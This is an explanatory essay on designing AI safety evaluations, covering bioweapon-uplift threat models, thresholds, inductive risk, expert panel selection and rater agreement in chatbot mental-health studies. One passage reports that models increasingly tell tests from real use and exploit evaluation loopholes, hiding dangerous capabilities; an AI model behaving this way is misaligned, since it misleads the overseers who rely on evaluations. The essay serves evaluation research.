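# How AI safety evaluations involve experts and the public when scientists disagree

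## What an AI safety evaluation estimates and why experts disagree

An AI safety evaluation is a test, or more often a set of tests, of whether an AI system could cause serious harm or help a person cause it. Companies that build the most capable general-purpose systems run these evaluations before they release a new model, and outside groups run others. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of more capable models, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific survey that governments initiated at a 2023 summit. Most of these arrangements remain voluntary.

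Safety engineers traditionally describe a risk by how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. An evaluation shows only what a system did on certain tasks under certain conditions. Inferring from those results how dangerous the system is takes several steps. Each step requires a judgment by the evaluation designer, the person or body that decides what to test, how to score it and what result counts as worrying. Specialists who have read the same results can disagree about any of these judgments.

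### From a risk question to a decision

Some AI safety evaluations test whether a language model would help a novice make a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because testing before release could not rule out meaningful help to novices.

Evaluators have to define the question's terms before they can test it. A "novice" might be a person with no scientific training or a biology graduate who has never handled a dangerous organism. "Help" is measured as uplift, which is how much an AI system raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with doing it without the system. "Without the system" may mean with a search engine or with last year's model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that developers use different baselines and warns of a "boiling frog" dynamic: if each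 company compares its new model with whatever is already on the market, each increase in danger can look small while the total grows.

The designer then needs a threat model, a step-by-step account of how the system could contribute to the harm. Roughly, an attacker must form a plan, obtain materials, produce an agent and release it, and may fail at any of these steps. The designer has to judge where novices fail now. A model that answers questions well is a serious concern if novices fail mainly for lack of information, but it may change little if they fail in the laboratory because they lack hands-on practice and have nobody there to correct them.

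Volunteers can't be allowed to attempt the dangerous task, so the designer picks a safe proxy task, such as a written exam on laboratory troubleshooting or a harmless procedure that novices carry out in a working laboratory. The designer is judging that success on the proxy is informative about success at the real task. Social scientists call this construct validity, and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan put it first among the qualities of a good evaluation at a June 2024 workshop, whose proceedings are the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025). Exams are much easier to run than laboratory trials, and Hanna Wallach of Microsoft Research observed at the same workshop that people usually measure what is easy to measure, whatever its importance.

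A model's first answer is rarely its best. Testers can rephrase their requests, give the model tools, allow it more computing time or remove its tendency to refuse, and they must decide when they have done enough to match a determined attacker. Researchers call this work elicitation, which is different from expert elicitation, the process of obtaining numerical judgments from people. Bengio and colleagues add that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. A low score may therefore mean either that the model cannot do the task or that the testers did not get it to.

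Scoring can look mechanical, but it involves both statistical uncertainty and judgment. In an invented example, 10 of 50 novices finish the proxy task using only a search engine, and 14 of another 50 finish it with the model's help. The measured uplift is 8 percentage points, but because the groups are small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −9 to +25 points. These results are consistent with a model that has no effect and with one that more than doubles a novice's chance of finishing. Someone also has to decide, before the uplift is calculated, what counts as finishing and whether a nearly correct result earns credit.

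The next step is to compare the score with a threshold, the level of capability or risk at which a developer or regulator has said it will act. In frontier AI, the threshold is most often a level of capability. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* points out that this stands in for risk without expressing how likely or how severe the harm would be. A developer that says it will act once a model "meaningfully" assists a novice has judged, if only by default, how much extra chance of an outbreak is acceptable, but it can leave that amount unstated.

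Finally, the company decides whether to release the model, release it with safeguards, delay it, or test it further. The companies that added safeguards in 2025 did so because they could not rule out that their models provided help. A company that required proof of help before adding safeguards could have released the model without them on the same results.

### Which disagreements more data could settle

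People who dispute such an evaluation may be disputing different kinds of claim. *Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025), by three researchers who study organisations, offers a workable way to sort them. It treats an opinion as the end of a chain of premises, which can be of five types: claims about what is or was the case, forecasts of what will happen, causal claims that one thing produces or prevents another, definitions, and moral or evaluative claims that something is good or bad. The paper draws on earlier work by two of the three, which holds that research may resolve factual and causal differences, while moral differences call for negotiation.

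Data can settle most disputes of fact. Someone can look up whether a model answered 70% of the exam questions correctly, or whether a document was already freely available, if whoever holds the records will share them. In biosecurity they often will not, so these disputes can stay unresolved.

Disagreements about forecasts are harder to resolve. Two biologists may agree about today's model but disagree about whether anyone will attempt an attack with its successor in the next three years. The outcome usually becomes clear only after the decision has been made, and for rare catastrophes, three years without one is weak evidence about which forecast was better. Data on past attempts can bring forecasts closer together but won't eliminate the disagreement.

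Experts disagree about causal claims throughout the threat model. The revised version of *Why They Disagree* (September 2026) catalogues speakers' causal arguments. One speaker, whose argument closely fits the running example, argued that language models add nothing meaningful to ordinary information sources, that building a bioweapon takes real-world expertise AI cannot supply, and that even capable actors hold back because they cannot protect themselves. Three others argued that AI makes destructive capabilities cheaper and more accessible to people who want to cause maximum harm. An experiment with novices can test the claim about expertise, at least on a harmless task, but no experiment can test what a capable attacker would fear. New data may therefore settle only part of a causal dispute.

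Data cannot settle what "novice" or "meaningful" should mean, but the parties can agree on definitions. Sometimes this ends a long dispute, because each side accepts the other's result once it knows what the result refers to. Often, though, the parties disagree about a definition because of what will follow from it. If a finding of "meaningful uplift" triggers expensive safeguards, they will argue about the phrase with those safeguards in mind.

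The remaining disagreement is about values, such as how many needless delays are acceptable to prevent one catastrophe, and whose losses count. More data will not settle this disagreement, but it can make it irrelevant to the decision. If tests showed beyond reasonable doubt that a model gave no help at all in causing a catastrophe, people with very different values would all release it.

### Where speakers on one podcast part ways

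Truong and colleagues then counted the types of premise at the root of public disagreement about AI risk. For the December 2025 version of their paper, they gathered 463 transcripts, up to April 2025, of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-form interview programme with many guests from AI research and industry. GPT-4.1 split each transcript into topics. Two other language models, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, separately summarised what each guest said about AI and extracted the chain of premises behind each conclusion, including premises the guest needed but left unstated. GPT-4.1 then reconciled the two outputs. This produced 1,130 conclusions about AI's risks and impacts, each labelled optimistic, pessimistic or neutral.

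On existential risk, the possibility that AI ends or permanently cripples humanity, the researchers paired each of 26 optimistic conclusions with each of 43 pessimistic ones. Of the 1,118 pairs, 1,072 contained a real disagreement. For each of these, the researchers used the models to look for the root, the conflict that does not depend on any earlier conflict in the two chains. For the AI scientist Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, the root was between LeCun's premise that designers can control AI behaviour and Yampolskiy's premise that controlling superintelligence is fundamentally impossible.

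A raw count of roots would mislead because guests use some types of premise far more than others. The paper therefore compares each type's share of the roots with its average share of all premises in the paired chains, which is the share expected if roots fell on premises at random. The September 2026 revision repeated this comparison on a larger set of 7,477 disagreeing pairs, built from 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions. In this set a pair can have several roots, and the reported figure is a type's average share of the roots within a pair.

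| Type of premise | Share of roots, 2025 (%) | Share of premises, 2025 (%) | Share of roots, 2026 (%) | Share of premises, 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 36.9 | 28.0 | 40.2 | 28.7 |
| Forecast | 26.7 | 15.1 | 25.7 | 10.7 |
| Factual | 18.8 | 38.1 | 19.0 | 38.6 |
| Definitional | 17.3 | 3.7 | 4.0 | 5.5 |
| Moral or evaluative | 1.2 | 15.1 | 11.1 | 16.6 |

Three of the rows changed little between 2025 and 2026. Guests disagree over causes and forecasts more often than their use of such premises would predict, and over facts about half as often as it would predict. The other two rows changed substantially. Definitions looked like a major source of conflict in 2025 and a minor one in 2026, and the share of roots in values rose ninefold. The later figures make it hard to maintain the 2025 abstract's claim that the disagreements involve no significant difference over moral values.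 In the revision, values account for 16% of all the conflicts found about existential risk, whether at the root or further along. In a separate debate about how AI affects human relationships, they make up 30% of the roots. The leading source of disagreement about employment also changed, from causal premises in 2025 (59% of only 39 pairs) to forecasts in 2026 (48% of 833).

The method has weaknesses that limit how far these findings can be applied. The guests are prominent people whom one host chose to invite. About 88% of them are men, and academics and technology executives make up over 60% of those who discussed AI risk. Pairing everyone with everyone uses each optimistic conclusion 43 times and each pessimistic one 26 times, so the 1,072 pairs carry much less information than 1,072 independent pairs would. The revision accounts for this by resampling conclusions instead of pairs, and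 it still finds an excess of causal roots of 11.5 percentage points, with an interval from 6.4 to 16.9. Language models made the classifications. On existential risk, the two working models both identified a given conflict 74% of the time, and when they did, they agreed on its type in 85% of cases. This agreement is somewhat reassuring, but both models can make the same mistake. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted chains and accepted 196 without reservation, which supports the extraction but is little evidence that the roots were chosen correctly.

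Two further cautions matter more for evaluations. First, the types describe a statement's form, which is a poor guide to whether evidence could settle it. The models classified the disagreement between LeCun and Yampolskiy as "factual", although no one can settle it by looking up the answer. Truong and colleagues rank the causal questions by how much research could help answer them. Experiments or simulations could directly address a few, such as the effects of regulation, and could set bounds on others, such as whether safeguards work. They could do almost nothing to settle whether advanced AI is inherently dangerous. Second, guests left more than 90% of the moral premises in the 2025 data unstated, and the models filled them in with statements such as "humanity being destroyed is bad", which everyone accepts. The guests were not setting a threshold, and had little occasion to say what chance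 of disaster they would accept in exchange for what benefit.

### How much evidence is enough

Setting a threshold raises the problem that philosophers of science call inductive risk, the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Rudner (1953) made the classic argument in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their job, but evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so they must decide whether the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, we should require stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

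A little arithmetic shows the force of this for the biology case. Let *p* be the probability that the model gives a novice real help. Let *L* be the expected loss if it does and the company releases it without safeguards, and *C* the cost of safeguards that turn out to be needless. Assuming the safeguards work, they are worth having when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means when

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

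Someone who thinks the loss (*L*) would be 9 times the cost (*C*) should act once *p* passes 10%, while someone who thinks it would be 99 times the cost should act once *p* passes 1%. If both read the test results and conclude that *p* = 5%, they agree on all the science and still decide differently. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) advises designers to aim for "good, not perfect" thresholds and to err on the side of safety when data are scarce. That may well be sound advice, but it depends on a judgment about *L* and *C*. A biologist who feared losing a useful research tool could accept every empirical claim behind it and still choose a higher threshold.

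One objection is that the scientist need not accept any hypothesis. The evaluator could report *p* = 5% and leave the company, the regulator or the public to supply *L* and *C*, which would keep value judgments out of the science. Rudner anticipated this objection and answered that a scientist who settles on 5% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 5%. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with Rudner's critics about his argument but rebuilds his conclusion for scientists who advise governments. Her case rests partly on the form in which advisers must communicate their results and partly on the difference between private and public decisions.

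A second reply seems stronger for AI evaluations. Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, recounts how earlier philosophers had tried to reserve the justification of theories for reason and evidence alone. In a 2000 paper, she had argued that the risk of error enters long before the final verdict, for instance when a pathologist must call a borderline tissue slide cancerous or benign. Calling the doubtful slides cancerous produces more false alarms, and calling them benign produces more misses. AI evaluations involve many similar judgments. Giving credit for nearly correct laboratory results raises the estimate of danger, and stopping early when trying to draw out a model's ability lowers it. These choices have already moved the figure up or down by the time anyone reports 5%.

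The objection still partly holds. An evaluator who reports the estimate separately from the threshold lets people with other values use the estimate, which a bare verdict of "safe" does not. But value judgments can still enter the estimate through earlier choices, and a reader who does not know those choices cannot tell whether they pushed the estimate up or down.

### Three reasons to involve other people

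When an evaluation requires this many judgments, its designer has reasons to involve other people in making some of them. Those reasons differ, but people who argue for "participation" or "expert input" often treat them as the same.

Some people know things that an evaluation's designer does not. Kenneth Holstein of Carnegie Mellon University told the National Academies workshop that designers often leave domain experts out when they decide what a measure means and how to apply it, which leads to misleading evaluations. In the biology case, a laboratory instructor who has watched beginners fail for twenty years may know more about the decisive step than anyone at an AI company. Formal credentials are a rough guide to this kind of knowledge. Involving such a person has worked if the evaluation becomes more accurate.

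Other people have a claim to a say because they will bear the consequences, even if they know no virology. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, accuse AI companies and safety-focused organisations of taking over life-or-death decisions about tolerable risk and subverting democratic processes in doing so. They write about military use, but their complaint applies wherever a developer picks its own threshold. Alex Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy organisation, suggested advisory councils drawn from affected groups. For a biological threshold, those groups would include the people an outbreak would reach and the researchers who would lose a tool if safeguards blocked legitimate questions. Their claim to a say applies most directly to *L* and *C*, and hardly at all to whether a proxy task is a good one.

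Scrutiny is a separate reason to involve outsiders. An outsider with no special knowledge and nothing at stake can still find a mistake if she is independent and can see how the designer did the work. Givens gave an example from New York City, where a law requires audits of automated hiring tools for bias by race, ethnicity or sex. Advocates asked why it did not cover disability and were told that disability discrimination would be too hard to measure. Their question revealed that the audit's scope had been chosen for convenience. Such critics need access and someone who is obliged to answer them, and designers who want their help must accept that a good critic may be unfriendly.

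One person can qualify on several of these counts, but qualifying on one does not mean qualifying on another. Virologists can identify where beginners fail, but they have no special authority over how much risk a city should accept. Likewise, a citizens' panel can accept a threshold, but doing so does not verify the evaluation's scoring.

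## Choosing the experts who design and score an evaluation

Some experts help the designer of an AI safety evaluation write the threat model, the tasks and the rubric, which is the guide raters follow when scoring. Others score the system's output. A bad choice of design experts is harder to notice than a bad choice of scorers, because all the scorers work from the rubric the design experts helped write.

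Forum AI's *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI* calls the selection of experts arguably the most consequential design choice. Forum AI runs evaluations with its own expert panels, so it has a stake in that conclusion. Studies of clinicians who rated chatbots give the claim some independent support.

### From the threat model to a panel

For each link in the threat model, the designer can write down the question that needs answering, then look for people who have already had to answer it in their work. In the biology case, the list might look like this.

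| Part of the evaluation | Question | Who is likely to know |
|---|---|---|
| Forming a plan | Which gaps in understanding stop a novice? | People who teach beginners |
| Obtaining materials | How well do suppliers' checks work? | Biosecurity staff at suppliers |
| Producing the agent | Where do beginners fail, and why? | Laboratory instructors and technicians |
| Releasing it | How far would a crude attempt spread? | Epidemiologists |
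| Testing the model | Have testers seen the model's best work? | Engineers who have tested similar models |
| Scoring | Could the difference be chance? | Statisticians |

Hardly anyone has the expertise for every row of the table. A laboratory instructor who knows where beginners go wrong has no reason to know how much a change of wording or an added tool alters a model's answers. Engineers know more about this, but their knowledge goes out of date as new models appear. An engineer can also get a model to write a fluent protocol without being able to tell that one of its steps would fail.

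In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) tested VERA-MH, an automated evaluation of how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide. Clinicians wrote ten profiles of imaginary users, and language models played those users in 90 conversations with chatbots. When clinicians read the conversations and rated each user's suicide risk, only 72% of their ratings matched the profile. In 53 of the 59 mismatches they rated the risk lower than the profile specified, so part of the test was milder than its designers intended. An evaluation like this needs both people who know patients, to notice the problem, and people who know how models follow instructions, to fix it.

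Designers can also ask different panels different questions. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) examined what a chatbot must learn about a user before it can give safe advice. On each theme, ten professionals ranked facts about the user by how much they matter for safety, and 100 regular users of language models ranked facts by how likely they would be to mention them. The paper acknowledges that the users' answers are only what people say they would disclose, but the professionals were no better placed to say what users would disclose.

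Once the questions are listed, the designer should look for people who answer them differently. Job titles are a poor guide to this, since a virologist and an epidemiologist may hold the same view on the point that decides the score. Forum AI selects people from different professions, on the reasonable ground that a journalist and a former policymaker, for example, catch different distortions in an account of a military strike. A more direct method is to ask candidates, before recruiting them, two or three questions whose answers will decide the score, such as whether a written exam can show that a novice could carry out a procedure. The designer can also ask each recruit to name a competent colleague who thinks the recruit is wrong.

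The designer then records each person's interests: employers, funding, shares, public commitments, and any part in building what they will score. A connection needn't disqualify someone, because many people who know a company's models well have worked with that company. All six raters in Bentley and colleagues' study worked for Spring Health, the company that makes VERA-MH, and one had helped write the user profiles. Because the researchers had kept track of this, they were able to leave that person's answers out of their analysis of how realistic the simulated users were. Forum AI goes further and uses only named experts, arguing that experts with a public reputation are harder to pressure. Naming people also lets outsiders check their interests. But an expert may hesitate to score against a position she has defended in public, so it may be better to publish the names without saying who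 gave which score.

The designer should set the panel's size and the rules for removing and replacing members before anyone sees results. Good reasons to remove a member include unfinished work, an undisclosed interest or a failed attention check. The replacement should answer the same question on the list and, where possible, hold a similar view. Without such rules, a designer may remove a rater as an "outlier" when that rater is the panel's only member from a respectable school of thought.

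### Measuring agreement between raters

Inter-rater reliability is the degree to which different raters, scoring the same items separately, give the same scores. The percentage of scores that match is a poor measure of it, because two raters who call almost everything safe will usually match whatever they are looking at. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

*D*ₒ is the observed disagreement between raters on the same item, and *D*ₑ is the disagreement between scores picked at random from the whole set. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. A negative value means raters' scores for the same item differ more than scores picked at random. Researchers often ask for at least 0.67 or 0.70 before they rely on a set of scores.

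A second common measure, the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between the items:

ICC = σ²(items) / [σ²(items) + σ²(raters) + σ²(residual)]

The rater term covers consistent differences in strictness between raters, and the residual covers everything else. By one widely used convention, values below 0.40 are poor and values of 0.75 or higher are excellent.

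Suppose four clinicians score four chatbot replies to a person in distress, from 1 (dangerous) to 5 (excellent). Raters 1 and 2 care most about whether the reply gives a crisis line, and raters 3 and 4 about whether it keeps the person talking.

| Reply | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Rater 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curt, gives a crisis line | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Warm, gives no crisis line | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
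| Warm, gives a crisis line | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Curt, gives no crisis line | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Four raters make six pairs per reply. Four of the six pairs disagree on each of the first two replies, and none disagree on the last two. Every disagreement here is the same size, so *D*ₒ is the share of pairs that disagree, which is 8 of 24, or 0.333. The sixteen scores contain eight 5s and eight 1s, so two scores picked at random differ in 64 of 120 cases, and *D*ₑ is 0.533. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.333/0.533, or about 0.38. This makes the panel look unreliable, even though Raters 1 and 2 agree perfectly with each other, as do Raters 3 and 4.

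The averages hide this disagreement. The first two replies would have had the same averages if all four clinicians had thought them mediocre, but nobody on this panel did. The averages also depend on who was invited. If the designer replaces Rater 3 with another clinician who cares most about crisis lines, the first reply's average rises to 4 and the second's falls to 2.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 chatbot answers

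In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) found something close to this pattern among real experts. They wrote nine prompts for each of ten kinds of risk, such as a chatbot supporting suicidal ideation or colluding with delusions. The nine prompts varied in how severe the person's condition was and how directly the person described it. Four models (GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2) answered all 90 prompts.

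The researchers chose three certified psychiatrists who differed in subspecialty, theoretical orientation and the patients they see to score the 360 answers. In a 90-minute session, the psychiatrists practised on other examples and discussed their differences. Each then worked alone, without knowing which model had written an answer, and scored each answer on eight factors from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). Afterwards, each gave an interview of 45 to 60 minutes.

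| Factor | ICC, single rater | Alpha | Mean, A | Mean, B | Mean, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
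| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability | 0.274 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |
| All factors | 0.269 | 0.147 | 4.19 | 3.76 | 3.64 |

The three psychiatrists' scores had poor reliability on every factor. Pooled across factors, only about 27% of the variation in scores came from differences between the answers. Averaging their scores raised the pooled intraclass correlation coefficient to 0.525, which is only fair.

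Jafari and colleagues attribute the disagreement to three clinical philosophies they identified in interviews. Expert A first considered whether an answer could hurt someone, and passed most answers that could not. Expert B worried that a safe but cold answer would make a person close the chat and never seek help. Expert C stressed that an answer suited to one culture may be wrong for another, and that a chatbot has no information about a user's circumstances. The experts disagreed most about boundaries. C gave high marks only when an answer explicitly reminded users that the chatbot was an AI and not a professional, while A was satisfied if the answer was not presented as therapy and suggested professional help. The researchers conclude that an average of such scores does not represent any psychiatrist's judgment and that better measurement would not remove the conflict.

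They also report that the psychiatrists disagreed most where safety matters most. They measured this by the mean absolute deviation, the average distance between the psychiatrists' scores and the panel's mean for the same answer. It was 0.598 for answers to prompts about suicidal ideation and 0.461 for answers about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), a gap of 0.137 with a 95% interval from 0.024 to 0.256. The gap is probably real, but it is only about a seventh of a point on a five-point scale, and disagreement was highest for answers that might reinforce hallucinations (0.602). Disagreement depended far more on the criterion being scored than on the topic of the prompt. Psychiatrists A and C were 1.69 points apart on boundaries and 0.40 apart on active listening.

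Some of the paper's other interpretations go further than its data. The researchers take the negative alpha for boundaries as a sign that when one psychiatrist scored high, others scored low. But alpha can also be negative when some raters are consistently stricter than others, even if they don't rank the answers in opposite orders. C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers, while A mostly gave higher scores. The slightly positive ICC suggests that the three psychiatrists' rankings weakly agreed. The paper also describes C as seeing the most potential harm, because C's scores for severity and likelihood were the highest. On the printed rubric, however, a 5 means no foreseeable harm. If the psychiatrists followed it, C saw the least potential harm of the three and found the answers inadequate for other reasons.

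The rubric may have caused part of the split over boundaries. It gives a 2 for "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans" and a 4 for a clear role statement with a recommendation of professional care. An answer that has no disclaimer but refers the person to a doctor fits neither score. C seems to have based the score on the missing disclaimer, and A on the advice itself. Two separate yes-or-no questions would probably have brought their scores together and let them debate openly how much a missing disclaimer should count.

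The study also had only one psychiatrist for each of the three philosophies, so it can't distinguish a school of thought from a personal habit. Nobody scored the same answer twice, so it can't show how consistent each psychiatrist was either. Jafari and colleagues present their result as an existence proof that needs replication, which seems right. Related work suggests that such low agreement is not a one-off. In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026), six senior diabetes clinicians rated answers about glucose monitoring with a single-rater ICC of 0.272, almost the same as the psychiatrists' pooled figure. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, obtained 0.31 from 27 clinicians who rated how concerning chatbots' behaviour was.

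### Why some clinicians agree much more

Bentley and colleagues got a very different result on a similar task. Six licensed clinicians, three per conversation, rated the 90 simulated conversations on five dimensions of safety. Their overall alpha was 0.77, and all three raters gave the same rating in 75% of cases. When two clinicians differed, the most common split (27.5% of disagreements) was between "Best Practice" and "High Potential for Harm", so the disagreements were often severe.

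Several things could explain why this figure differs from Jafari's. The clinicians filled in a form of 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot asked at least one clear, direct question about safety or suicidal thoughts when needed. They worked for the same employer and received feedback on their agreement after every 30 conversations. Their ratings were also spread fairly widely over the four categories, whereas Jafari's psychiatrists gave most answers good marks. When the answers being rated differ little, even modest differences between raters account for much of the variation and lower the coefficients.

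The rubric probably mattered most. *VERA-MH* (2026), the paper on the benchmark, attributes higher agreement between experts and language models partly to narrower questions and a fixed order of decisions. But a narrower question often assumes an answer to a disputed one. The VERA-MH rubric classes a failure to disclose AI status as "Suboptimal but Low Potential for Harm". Jafari's Expert C might well have objected to that classification, but raters who follow the rubric have to apply it. The people who wrote the rubric had already decided how much a missing disclaimer matters, so the scores no longer show the disagreement.

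High agreement among raters is good evidence that they understood the rubric but much weaker evidence that the rubric is right. A designer who wants both consistent scoring and a sound rubric can recruit people who disagree to help write it, and record which disputes each item settles, before training raters to apply it consistently. VERA-MH's developers did some of this by taking comments from outside experts and people with lived experience over several months.

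Training alone does less to resolve disagreement among experts. In *SAFE-Teen* (2026), an evaluation of chatbots in conversations with adolescents about mental health, two calibration sessions helped align the clinicians' ratings. Disagreements persisted, however, and the group agreed that the "ground truth of clinical safety" can be quite subjective.

### What OpenAI published about its clinicians

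Developers have recruited clinicians on a much larger scale. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes the work of more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners, drawn from a network of nearly 300 clinicians who have practised in 60 countries. Each did one or more of four tasks: writing ideal responses, analysing model responses, rating the safety of responses and giving general advice. Psychiatrists and psychologists also compared over 1,800 responses from an updated GPT-5 and older models. They judged that the updated model gave 39% fewer undesired responses than GPT-4o in conversations about psychosis, mania and similar emergencies, 52% fewer on self-harm and suicide, and 42% fewer on emotional reliance.

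The clinicians agreed on whether a response was desirable in 71% to 77% of cases, which OpenAI calls fair reliability. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the figure, since Jafari and colleagues note that major papers on training models from human feedback rarely do. But the figure isn't corrected for chance agreement, which depends on how often clinicians called responses desirable, and OpenAI did not publish that rate. If two clinicians each approve half of the responses, they will agree half the time by chance, and 71% to 77% corresponds to a corrected score of about 0.42 to 0.54. If they each approve 80%, chance agreement is 68% and the corrected score is only about 0.09 to 0.28. For comparison, pairs of Bentley's clinicians agreed in 83% of cases when choosing among four categories.

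It is also unclear whether any of the clinicians who graded responses, whom OpenAI describes as independent, had also written ideal responses or helped to define what the company wanted. If some had, they were partly checking whether the model had learned their own advice. That check is useful, but it is not an outside judgment of whether the advice was good.

The safety scores published with the model don't show that clinicians had disagreed on roughly a quarter of the similar responses they judged. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the share of responses that did not break the company's mental health policy rose from 27.3% to 92.6% on a test built from cases that earlier models had handled badly. Language models graded the responses.

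A language model used as a judge can be very consistent, but this does not show which clinicians are right. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that their judge's scores correlated with an individual clinician's at 0.49, while two clinicians' scores correlated at only 0.41. Any judge that closely tracks the average opinion would be expected to show this pattern, since one person's scores are usually closer to the average than to another person's. In Bentley's study, the judges agreed well with the clinicians' majority overall but missed 15% to 23% of the ratings the majority had placed in the most harmful category.

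### Changing the raters changes the score

In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) tested how the choice of raters affects safety ratings. They recruited 637 people in 30 groups of roughly equal size, defined by age, gender and ethnicity, to rate how harmful 1,000 AI-generated images were. They then simulated the usual small panels by drawing five ratings from one group and five from everyone else, and repeated this 100 times. Of the 450 images in the bias category, panels of South Asian, Latinx or Black raters each tended to flag between 24 and 28 that the remaining raters passed. Women flagged more images than men in every category.

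So replacing the panel reversed the verdict on about 5% or 6% of the images showing possible bias. Even that probably overstates the usual effect, because the researchers had picked images on which earlier raters were split. Differences between individual raters from different groups were modest too. The probability that a Black rater gave a higher score for personal harm than a White rater was 0.57, where 0.50 would mean no difference. Demographic variety therefore catches some harms that a uniform panel would miss, but a person's group is a weak predictor of how that person will rate a given image.

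Rastogi and colleagues also compared the diverse pool with raters trained in safety policy, who missed many of the biased images that the pool had flagged. The scoring explains part of this difference, because the researchers took the higher of each person's answers about harm to themselves and harm to others. They had no demographic data on the trained raters, so they could not tell whether training or background explained the difference.

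Ordinary users can report whether advice seems usable, but one study suggests they should not be the ones to decide whether it is sound. In *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026), people rated how confident they would be in following a chatbot's advice about, for instance, a partner who uses technology to stalk or control them, and how difficult following it would be. Their ratings did not differ significantly between answers that experts considered perfect and answers that experts considered flawed. The choice of rater also matters when software replaces people. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), any two language models used as raters gave conflicting safety labels to 10% to 20% of the same samples.

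Leaving out each rater in turn and recalculating shows how far a result depends on one person. *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026) did this with four raters, who compared an AI system's consultations with human ones. The AI system led by 1.10 to 1.60 points whichever rater was removed, although individual raters put its lead anywhere from 0.64 to 2.34. A comparison between two systems can hold up despite this much variation, because a strict rater is usually strict with both. One rater can more easily change whether a system meets a threshold, because that depends on its absolute score. Jafari's three psychiatrists gave an average score of 3.16 on boundaries, which would have been 3.68 without psychiatrist C. A developer that required 3.5 would therefore have failed the models with C on the panel and passed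 them without C.

Adding raters makes their average score more reliable. If a single rater has reliability *r*, the average of *k* raters from the same pool has reliability *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). With the psychiatrists' pooled reliability of 0.269, a designer would need nine raters to reach 0.75, or 32 for boundaries alone. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) offers a way to estimate the number needed by simulation before collecting the full data. It finds that with a fixed budget it can be better to collect many ratings on fewer items, sometimes as many as 100 per item. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) adds that designers who ignore differences between raters will overestimate the statistical significance of their results.

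A large panel makes the average score more precise, but not necessarily right, because the score still depends on the panel's mix of philosophies. Even with 32 psychiatrists, a different mix would give a different average.

### What to do when raters differ

Evaluations usually settle disagreements between experts by majority vote. Bentley and colleagues used the rating that at least two of three clinicians gave, and let the psychologist decide the one case in which all three differed. This works well when disagreements come from mistakes, because two people are less likely to make the same mistake than one. But if the panel contains two schools of thought, the result depends only on which has more members. A majority vote can also discard the most important warning. If two clinicians call a reply best practice and the third sees a high potential for harm, a safety evaluation should at least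 have that reply reviewed again. Jafari and colleagues recommend using disagreement in this way.

Adjudication, in which raters discuss a disputed item and settle on one score, can correct misreadings and bring out facts that one rater missed. Jafari and colleagues doubt that it could have helped their psychiatrists, arguing that it would require one of them to abandon a defensible philosophy and that long discussion may produce conformity. They did not try it, however, and some of the dispute over boundaries looks like confusion that discussion would clear up. The Delphi method, in which experts see the group's anonymous answers and may revise their own, is meant to keep the exchange of reasons while reducing the pressure to conform. The designer should keep the scores from before any discussion, so that others can see whether raters changed their minds over a fact or gave in to pressure.

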